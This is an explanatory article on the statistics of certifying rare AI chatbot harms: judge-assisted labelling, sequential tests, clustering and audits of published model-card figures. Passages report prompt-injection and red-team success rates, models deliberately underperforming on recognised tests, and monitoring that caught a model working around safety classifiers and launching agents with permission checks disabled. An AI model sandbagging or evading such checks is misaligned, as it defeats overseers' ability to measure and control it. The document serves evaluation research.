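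Limits on the judge's sensitivity, the share of harms it flags, can matter a great deal when harm is rare. If people confirm flagged harms at a rate of 0.8 per 1,000 and the judge's sensitivity is assumed to be at least 0.8, the total rate is between 0.8 and 1.0 per 1,000. Without that limit, the same data would be consistent with any number of missed harms. The estimate can be badly wrong if the assumed limit is wrong. For example, if the true sensitivity is 0.3, the total rate is about 2.7 per 1,000.

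### Choosing item by item

Ham and colleagues' method, SCALE, either sends each item straight to a person or runs the AI judge first. If it runs the judge, it may also send the item to a person, with a probability that depends on the judge's report. SCALE keeps a running total of evidence, as Wald's sequential test does, and stops when the total reaches a boundary.

The rule comes from a lower bound on cost. As in the human-only bound, the evidence must average at least kl(1 − beta, alpha) when the better hypothesis is true, and a matching requirement applies when the other is true. An item can supply evidence through a direct human label, a judge's report, or a report followed by a human label, which adds only what the report left uncertain. The bound is the lowest cost of any mix of these that supplies enough evidence, and SCALE's cost approaches it as the permitted error rates become very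 small.

The judge above could replace most of the human labels if the evaluator knows its error rates. Having it judge every response and sending each flagged one to a person gives about 90% of the evidence that a human label on every response would. The KL bound then allows a test that uses an average of about 19,200 judged responses and 200 human labels, instead of 17,260 human labels. It also allows a test with about 284,000 judged responses and no human labels.

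However good the judge is, it can't reduce the number of responses that SCALE has to collect. Ham and colleagues prove that SCALE's pool, which is fixed in advance, must contain at least as many responses as the smallest fixed-size test with perfect labels. In the running example, that minimum is about 31,000 responses.

The numerical test used much more common events, comparing base rates of 10% and 20%. The judge had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Collecting an item and asking the judge each cost 1 unit. The table shows total costs when both of the test's error rates are limited to 1%, relative to using only people or only the judge, whichever is cheaper.

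| Cost of a human label | Saving from SCALE |
|---|---|
| 2 | none (0.15% more expensive) |
| 5 | 19.74% |
| 10 | 36.37% |
| 20 | 20.96% |
| 50 | about zero |

The mixture helps most when human labels are neither cheap nor extremely expensive. At a cost of 10 units and error limits of 0.01%, the saving rose to 39.16%. These percentages measure savings in total cost, including items and judge queries, not the reduction in human labels. They also don't apply to a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, where false alarms are a much larger share of the judge's flags.

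### Labelling only where two versions disagree

A team that updates a model may only need to show that the new version is no worse than the old one. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that two versions have the same error on any input where they give the same output. Their error rates therefore can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree, which a team can measure without any labels.

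The team first runs both versions on the same traffic. If the versions disagree on a small enough share of it, the update passes with no human labels. Otherwise, people label a sample of the disagreements, and a confidence sequence bounds the difference in error rates.

If the versions disagree on a share d of inputs and the permitted increase in errors is ε, the number of labels needed grows roughly as d²/ε². Labelling random traffic without using the disagreements needs about 1/d times as many labels, growing as d/ε². For versions that disagree 1% of the time, that is about 100 times as many. In Balachandran's tests, which replayed recorded data for 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. Updates that did need labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random labelling.

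This guarantee covers the change in the error rate, not the rate itself. If an old harm filter and its replacement both miss every sarcastic insult, they agree on those insults, so nobody labels them. Increases can also add up when a team compares each version only with the one before. Ten updates that each add just under 0.1 percentage points could add almost a full point.

The method works for classifiers such as harm filters, which often give identical outputs. Balachandran excludes open-ended text that a judge scores afterwards. Two versions of a chatbot rarely write exactly the same answer, so someone has to check the answers even when both are harmless.

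### Harms in the unflagged responses

Certifying that a harm rate is low requires an upper limit on the harms that the judge misses. Suppose the judge flags 1% of responses, and the evaluator reserves half of the tolerance for harms in the other 99%. She has to show that these harms make up less than 0.0005 of all responses, which means a rate below 0.0005/0.99 among the unflagged ones. With alpha at 5%, that takes

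ln(20) / −ln(1 − 0.0005/0.99), or 5,931 human labels with no harm.

That is almost twice the 2,995 labels of the ordinary zero-harm test, because she has halved the tolerance for the unflagged part.

She can do better by planning for no harms in either group. She then needs 2,965 clean labels on unflagged responses and 30 on flagged ones. The total is 2,995, the same as without the judge.

The 2,965 labels are needed however the judge's verdicts are used. Suppose one chatbot never does harm and another does harm in 1 response in 1,000, always in a way the judge misses. The judge flags 1% of each chatbot's responses, and human labellers find all the flagged responses harmless. Only human labels on unflagged responses can then tell the two chatbots apart, and the zero-harm bound sets how many of those labels are needed.

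A risk score doesn't solve this problem either. It can direct human labels towards high-scoring responses, but the harmful ones might all have low scores. If the evaluator trusts the score and has people label fewer low-scoring responses, the certificate depends on the score being reliable.

A judge helps far more with estimating a harm rate than with certifying that it is low. Reviewing flagged responses more often cut the labels needed to estimate the rate within a 20% margin from 96,000 to 16,100, because most harms were in the flagged group and people could count them with few labels. But to certify a harmless chatbot, the evaluator has to rule out harms that might all be among the unflagged responses.

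The saving is larger if the chatbot does some harm and the judge catches most of it. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 per 1,000 and the evaluator knows that flagged harms account for 0.45 of that. She has to show that missed harms contribute less than 0.55 per 1,000, when they actually contribute 0.05. This takes about 11,300 labels on unflagged responses, with up to two harms allowed, compared with 31,410 labels for the fixed-size test without a judge. She also needs labels on flagged responses to establish the 0.45.

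### Measuring what the judge misses

The evaluator can measure the judge's sensitivity on harmful examples she already has. If she knows that the judge catches most harmful responses, finding none among those it flags is strong evidence that few responses overall are harmful.

Suppose the judge flags 54 of 60 known harmful responses, the same score the human labellers got on planted harms. She again needs 4,639 random responses, but the judge reads them all and people review only the ones it flags, about 46 if the chatbot is harmless. If the reviewers find none harmful, she certifies the chatbot with a total error of at most 5%. This takes about 106 human labels, including the 60 examples, instead of 2,995.

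This saving depends on the judge catching the chatbot's real harms at least as often as it catches the collected ones. If half of the real harms are of a kind the judge never flags, and it catches 90% of the rest, a chatbot whose harm rate is at the tolerance passes about 12% of the time. If the judge flags none of the real harms, that chatbot always passes.

Like planted harms, collected examples may be easier to spot than the chatbot's typical harms, for instance because users report only the harms they notice. If the examples come from responses that the same judge flagged in the past, the judge's measured sensitivity will be close to 100% however many harms it misses. Ham and colleagues cite Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who found that apologetic or wordy phrasing can substantially change AI judges' safety verdicts. A judge might therefore catch harmful advice that is stated bluntly but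 miss the same advice when it follows an apology.

Ham and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a pilot sample from the same population as the main test. People label random items until they have found a set number of harmful and harmless ones, and the judge labels the same items. The pilot therefore never ends if the chatbot never does harm. When harm is rare, the pilot cancels out the judge's saving in human labels. Finding 60 harms at a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 60,000 human labels, almost twice as many as the fixed-size test.

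The procedure also widens its boundaries by a Hoeffding-type margin to allow for error in the pilot. With 60 examples of each kind, the margin on each of the judge's error rates is about 29 percentage points. In the running example, a margin that wide would make the procedure fall back on a human label for every item.

The evaluator could instead have people spot-check the unflagged responses, but a small check would not be enough. If they read 500 and find no harm, the harm rate among unflagged responses could still be as high as 6 per 1,000, six times the tolerance.

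Adding more judges helps only if they miss different harms. If each judge independently missed 10% of harms, all three judges in a panel would miss only about one harm in 1,000. But real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues compared 32 language models with human labels on three sets of questions about whether one sentence supports another. Based on the correlation between their errors, the 32 models were worth only about two independent votes.

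Those questions weren't about safety, and the vote count covers all errors, so it doesn't measure how often every judge would miss the same harm. But it is a good reason not to multiply the judges' miss rates together. Panel composition also matters. Li and colleagues made their panels more varied and slightly more accurate by replacing one or two strong but similar judges with weaker ones.

### Reducing the number of model runs

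If a harm occurs once in a million responses, generating enough responses can be too expensive, even if software labels them. Several methods reduce the number of model runs needed, but they don't necessarily reduce human labelling, because their tests often use an automatic checker.

Importance sampling draws responses from a substitute distribution in which harm is more common, then weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the substitute. Angell and colleagues used unsafe versions of language models as the substitute and reported a 10- to 20-fold gain over ordinary sampling. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) object in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that this and similar work offers no theoretical guarantee that the estimates are accurate.

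The estimate can be far too low if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the original model insults users with one phrase once in a million responses and with another phrase once in 100,000. The substitute uses the first phrase constantly and almost never uses the second. A sample from the substitute will probably contain only the first phrase, so the estimate will be about 1 in a million, but the true rate is 11 times that. The estimated standard error won't reveal the error, because it is calculated from the same sample.

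In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues change the distribution of inputs instead. Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000 runs. They tested three language models on school maths problems generated from templates and found that a small subset of inputs caused most of the failures. Their method learns which inputs these are and samples them more often. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling.

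This also gives an estimated failure rate. It suits maths templates because software can generate endless variations and check the answers. A chatbot's real traffic has no template, and its harms may not be concentrated in inputs that an algorithm can find. If people had to label the answers, fewer runs would also mean fewer human labels, but the labellers would still have to recognise every failure.

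Nazeri and colleagues do provide a guarantee, but only a lower bound on the harm rate. For a single prompt, they guide the search towards harmful responses and add up the probabilities that the original model gives to the distinct ones they find. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, because any harmful responses the search missed would only add to it. If the responses found have a total probability of 0.2%, the harm rate for that prompt is at least 0.2%. The bound holds even if the guidance is poor, and it needs no confidence level.

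This can prove that a rate is too high but not that it is low, because a search that finds nothing may have missed harmful responses. It also covers only one prompt at a time, whereas a chatbot's harm rate is an average over many. The proof assumes that the checker is correct and that text added after a harmful passage can't make the response harmless. The second assumption fails if the labelling rule allows a chatbot to quote an insult and then explain why it is wrong.

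Another approach extrapolates from a version of the model with less safety training. Researchers blend the two models in different proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the logarithm of the compliance rate changed roughly linearly with the proportion when the rate was below one half. The method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling.

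That 30-fold saving was for sorting prompts. The researchers took harmful requests that the model had refused in all 100 tries and tried to identify which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. Sorting prompts well doesn't require an accurate rate for each one. The extrapolated rate has no guarantee, because the researchers observed the straight line in only one pair of models. Extrapolation would also fail on the two insults in the earlier example, since blending in more of the unsafe version makes only the rarer insult more common.

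## Checking a published low harm rate

Most readers of a published harm rate can't repeat the test, but they can check how much it supports by looking in turn at the counts, the unit, the dependence between items, the source of the items and the claim. The examples here are Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

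### The counts

To check a published harm rate, a reader needs the exact number of harms found and of items tested, but developers rarely publish both. In a preliminary review of nine reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one harm result with both exact counts.

A percentage with a margin of error can partly substitute for the number of requests tested. Anthropic reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of clearly harmful requests, give or take 0.73 percentage points, without giving the number of requests. If that is an ordinary 95% margin, it would correspond to about 3,600 independent requests. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, the figure was 99.53%, give or take 0.08 points, which would correspond to roughly 28,000. The margins alone don't show whether Anthropic ran more requests in the app or calculated the two margins differently.

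The card reports a score of 99.67% ± 0.66 points on 300 prompts about election abuse, which matches one failure in 300. That margin extends the score above 100% and suggests a failure rate of at most 1%, but the exact 95% interval for one failure in 300 extends to 1.84%. In the app, the score was 100% with no margin, but 300 results without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%.

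Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 79% relied on pass/fail proportions. They recommend calling such a result an "observed frequency", because calling it a "probability" encourages readers to apply it beyond the test.

The 2026 card gives full counts for one low rate. It comes from a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The attack succeeded in four of 5,471 runs handled by Fable 5.1 and in one of 1,653 runs that a safety classifier had passed to an older model. The combined rate is five in 7,124, or 0.07%. This is below a tolerance of 1 in 1,000, but the exact 95% upper bound is 0.148%, which is above the tolerance even if every run was independent. A test that allows up to five harms needs about 10,510 runs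 to certify that tolerance.

### The unit

The Claude 2 card counted four flagged prompts out of 328 but sampled five responses to each prompt, so the rate per response was unclear. Kaur adds that, according to the card, about half of the responses to one of the four prompts went wrong, which means two or three of the five. If the other three prompts had between one and five bad responses each, the total was between 5 and 18 out of 1,640, or 0.3% to 1.1%.

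Anthropic's public announcement, *Claude 2*, gave no such count for this result. It said the model was "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses on a large set of harmful prompts. Suppose this was the 328-prompt test, and the older model had eight flagged prompts and the newer one four. If the two models were equally harmful, the newer one would still have four or fewer of the twelve flagged prompts about 19% of the time, so a difference of that size is weak evidence of improvement.

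In the prompt-injection test, the unit is one run of the agent against one attack. An attacker who can try again is more likely to succeed, and Anthropic reports a success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts. A tolerance of 1 in 1,000 is therefore much looser if it applies to each attempt than if it applies to each attacker.

The runs also covered only 37 scenarios, each with its own task and setting. The reported success rates were above zero for both coding and computer use (operating a graphical interface), so at least two scenarios had a successful attack, and at most five did. That is 5% to 14% of the scenarios.

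Red-team results need the same check. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and sent over 6,500 requests, without getting a working exploit from that model alone. The testers could adapt each request to the last answer, so the requests weren't independent and 6,500 can't be treated as a sample size. Kaur would instead ask how often the same campaign would succeed against a model known to be unsafe. In Kaur's illustrative figures, a campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so it is nine times as likely to fail against the safe model. If it would break the safe model 85% of the time, failure is only 1.5 times as likely. Laboratories often have models they could use for this comparison, but according to Kaur they almost never report the success rate against them.

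### The dependence between items

Related items tend to fail together, so each one adds less information than an unrelated item would. The usual measure of this loss is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of items in a cluster and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If ρ is 0 the items are independent, and if it is 1 every item in a cluster gives the same result. For a rare harm, ρ is close to the chance that a second item from a cluster is harmful when the first one is.

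The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, comes from the variance of the number of harms in a cluster of m items. Each item contributes its own variance, and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of items contributes ρ times as much. The total is m(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the variance of one item, compared with m times if the items were independent. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives an effective sample size.

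Benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, so the clusters can be large. Kaur calculates that with ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for clusters of 10 and 3.4 for clusters of 25. At that ρ, 3,000 responses in clusters of 25 carry about as much information as 880 independent ones.

For Claude 2, each prompt is a cluster of five responses. If all four flagged prompts had two or three bad responses, as one of them did, the correlation within a prompt (ρ) would be about 0.25 to 0.5 and the design effect 2 to 3. The 1,640 responses would then give about as much information as 550 to 820 independent ones.

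Repeated runs are still common. For a test of malicious coding requests, Anthropic ran 61 prompts ten times each and reports that the model refused 90.3% of the time. If the 610 runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.3 percentage points. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt (ρ) is 0.5, the effective sample size is 111 and the margin is 5.5 points. If every run of a prompt gives the same result, the effective sample size is 61 and the margin is 7.4 points. More runs per prompt would measure the model's behaviour on those 61 requests more precisely, but would reveal little about other requests.

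The published figures for prompt injection allow a rough estimate of the clustering. The 7,124 runs average about 193 per scenario. If the five successes fell in five different scenarios, there is no sign of clustering. At the other extreme, if four of the five fell in one scenario, ρ is about 0.012, assuming scenarios of equal size. With clusters this large, even that small ρ gives a design effect of about 3.3, so the 7,124 runs would be worth about 2,200 independent ones. Five successes are too few to estimate ρ well, so the true loss in effective sample size could be larger.

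Kaur calls putting 2,200 into the exact formula for the upper bound a heuristic, because the five successes would have to shrink in the same proportion, to 1.5, and the formula requires whole numbers of successes and independent trials. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound on the original counts together with a second interval from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial, in which each cluster has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

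The choice of model can matter a lot. Suppose an evaluator labels 3,000 responses, in clusters of ten with ρ = 0.1, from a chatbot whose harm rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. The table gives the chance that all 3,000 are harmless and the number of responses a zero-harm test would need to reduce that chance to 5%.

| Assumption about the clusters | Chance of 3,000 clean responses | Responses needed |
|---|---|---|
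| No clustering (ρ = 0) | 5.0% | 2,995 |
| One cluster in ten repeats a single result ten times, the rest are independent | 6.5% | 3,300 |
| Beta-binomial | 12.3% | 4,290 |
| Effective sample size put into the zero-harm formula | 20.6% | 5,690 |

The last three rows share the same cluster size and ρ. They differ because the chance of a clean sample depends on how many clusters contain any harm, which ρ doesn't determine. In this example, the effective sample size is the most cautious choice and requires labeling about a third more responses than the beta-binomial does.

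Under Kaur's reporting template, evaluators estimate ρ from the run or give an upper limit. They can't estimate ρ from a run with no harms, because the labels don't vary. They have to take ρ from an earlier test that found harms, or avoid the problem by drawing one item per cluster.

### The source of the items

Even with independent items, a test with no observed harm doesn't by itself put an upper limit on the harm rate in use, as Kaur argues. Suppose a chatbot always does harm on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 100,000 test items but 1 in 100 requests in use. A test of 3,000 items has a 97% chance of including no such requests, yet the harm rate in use is at least 1%, ten times the tolerance.

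An evaluator can restore a limit with an assumption that links the test to real use. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, and the chatbot treats the same request alike in both, the harm rate in use is at most ten times the test rate. To certify a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 in use, she must then show a rate below 1 in 10,000 in the test, which takes 29,956 clean labels. The assumption also has to cover nearly all the traffic. If 1 request in 1,000 is of a kind that the test could never contain, harm from those requests alone could reach the tolerance. Kaur also cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise, so the assumption that the chatbot treats the same request alike in both settings can fail too.

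Kaur measured how far two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use by comparing them with 9,089 real opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure compared the words in each text, and another used a neural network's representation of its meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other, depending on the measure, but about 0.06 to the real messages.

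This shows that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary traffic, but they were never designed to. Messages collected on any single theme would probably resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation. Kaur acknowledges that the figures don't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to measure this. The distance between the two benchmarks is also hard to interpret. Kaur describes them as covering a narrow and partly redundant region, but the reported distances put them about as far from each other as from ordinary messages. These measures can cast doubt on a linking assumption, but none of them gives a harm rate that could replace it.

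For a test made only of harmful requests, the reader also needs to know how common such requests are. Yu and colleagues show that two systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk once real-world prevalence is included. The 2026 card's 94.67% means that 5.33% of harmful requests got a harmful response. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, that adds about 0.05 harms per 1,000 requests. If 1 in 50 is harmful, it adds about 1.07, which is over the tolerance. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative, and the test left out safeguards it uses in production, so the real figures may be lower.

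The prompt-injection test uses 1,804 attacks from public competitions run by the company Gray Swan. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked across several models, so they are stronger than average. But Anthropic reports results only for models that weren't targets in the competitions, so none of the attacks were written against those models. An attacker who can adapt to the model may do much better.

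The same card describes an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then ran against Fable 5.1 on the same scenarios. Without extra protection against prompt injection, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts in 31 of the 40 scenarios. In the competition-based test, an attacker in a coding scenario succeeded only 0.3% of the time after 15 attempts. Anthropic describes the automated attacker's conditions as deliberately permissive, since real attackers seldom get to practise on the exact target. The two results still show how much a harm rate can depend on who wrote the items. Anthropic also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

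Monitoring real use avoids the mismatch with test items. In Anthropic's internal deployment, monitoring detected the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launching other agents with those checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This covers use by the company's staff, not its customers, and the figure counts only what the monitoring detected.

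### The claim that a clean result supports

In the prompt-injection test, five of 7,124 runs failed with these attacks and safeguards. The counts support a much weaker claim about new scenarios. If the 37 scenarios were a random sample and only two of them had a successful attack, an attack could still succeed in up to 16% of similar scenarios in a test of the same length.

When a test finds no harms at all, the reader can work out the upper bound, which is 0.57% for a suite of 520 items and 0.14% for one of 2,100. Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites asks for more than a bound. It compares an elevated harm rate with an acceptable one half as high, and asks how much a clean result should shift the odds between them. For n independent items, the odds that the system has the elevated rate q, rather than the acceptable rate p, are multiplied by

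((1 − q)/(1 − p))^n.

If the prior odds are even and releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, Kaur's rule requires the odds to fall by a factor of 100. The table gives the number of clean items needed for three factors.

| Elevated rate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
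| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The suites had between 250 and 2,100 items. Kaur concludes that they are adequate for harms at 1 in 100 and far too small for rarer ones. The conclusion about rarer harms is secure. A system with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would get a clean result on 520 items 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would get a clean result on 2,100 items 81% of the time. A quick check is to multiply the number of items by the harm rate. If the product is below one, a clean result is likely whether or not the system has that rate. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) finds a similar threshold for calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. When a test contains fewer than about one expected mistake, no method can detect such a mismatch.

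At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the 2,100-item suite meets all three standards, but AdvBench, with 520 items, misses the factor-of-100 standard, and HarmBench, with 400, misses even the factor-of-10 standard. The largest suite, SafetyBench, consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so it doesn't measure how often a model's own responses are harmful. The smallest, XSTest, uses safe prompts to test whether models refuse too often. Kaur acknowledges these differences but defends the comparison, arguing that people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

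The standard also leaves out how often an acceptable system would meet it. At a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and a factor of 10, a system has to produce 4,602 clean responses. A system with an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000 does so only 10% of the time. Doubling a small harm rate squares the chance of a clean result, so a system at the tolerance passes 1% of the time, one-tenth as often, which matches the factor of 10. For the same reason, a factor of 100 would pass only 1% of systems at the acceptable rate.

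Using the number of harms fixes this. As in Wald's test, about 1,386 more clean labels offset each harm. One harm in 5,988 responses is therefore as strong evidence as no harms in 4,602, and the evaluator can keep the same factor of 10 without failing a system for its first harm. The table compares four rules for the same two harm rates.

| Rule | Labels | Passes at 1 in 2,000 | Passes at 1 in 1,000 |
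|---|---|---|---|
| No harms | 4,602 | 10% | 1% |
| At most 34 harms, which guarantees a factor of 10 | about 51,700 | 95% | 0.6% |
| Label until the factor reaches 10 | about 15,000 on average at 1 in 2,000 | 100% eventually | at most 10% |
| At most 22 harms (the earlier exact test) | about 31,410 | 95% | 5% |

Like a confidence sequence, the third rule needs a cap on labels. The exact test can pass a system on evidence of only about 1.6 to 1 because it limits how often the rule certifies a bad system. Kaur's standard instead sets how strong the evidence must be for each individual result. A reader should check which guarantee a published certificate provides.

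Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint. Its audit assumes the same harm rates for all eight suites, and the only figure specific to each suite is its number of items. The audit therefore shows what a clean result of a given size could establish if the items were independent. It doesn't measure how harmful any model is. Clustering in a suite would raise every number in the table of required sizes.
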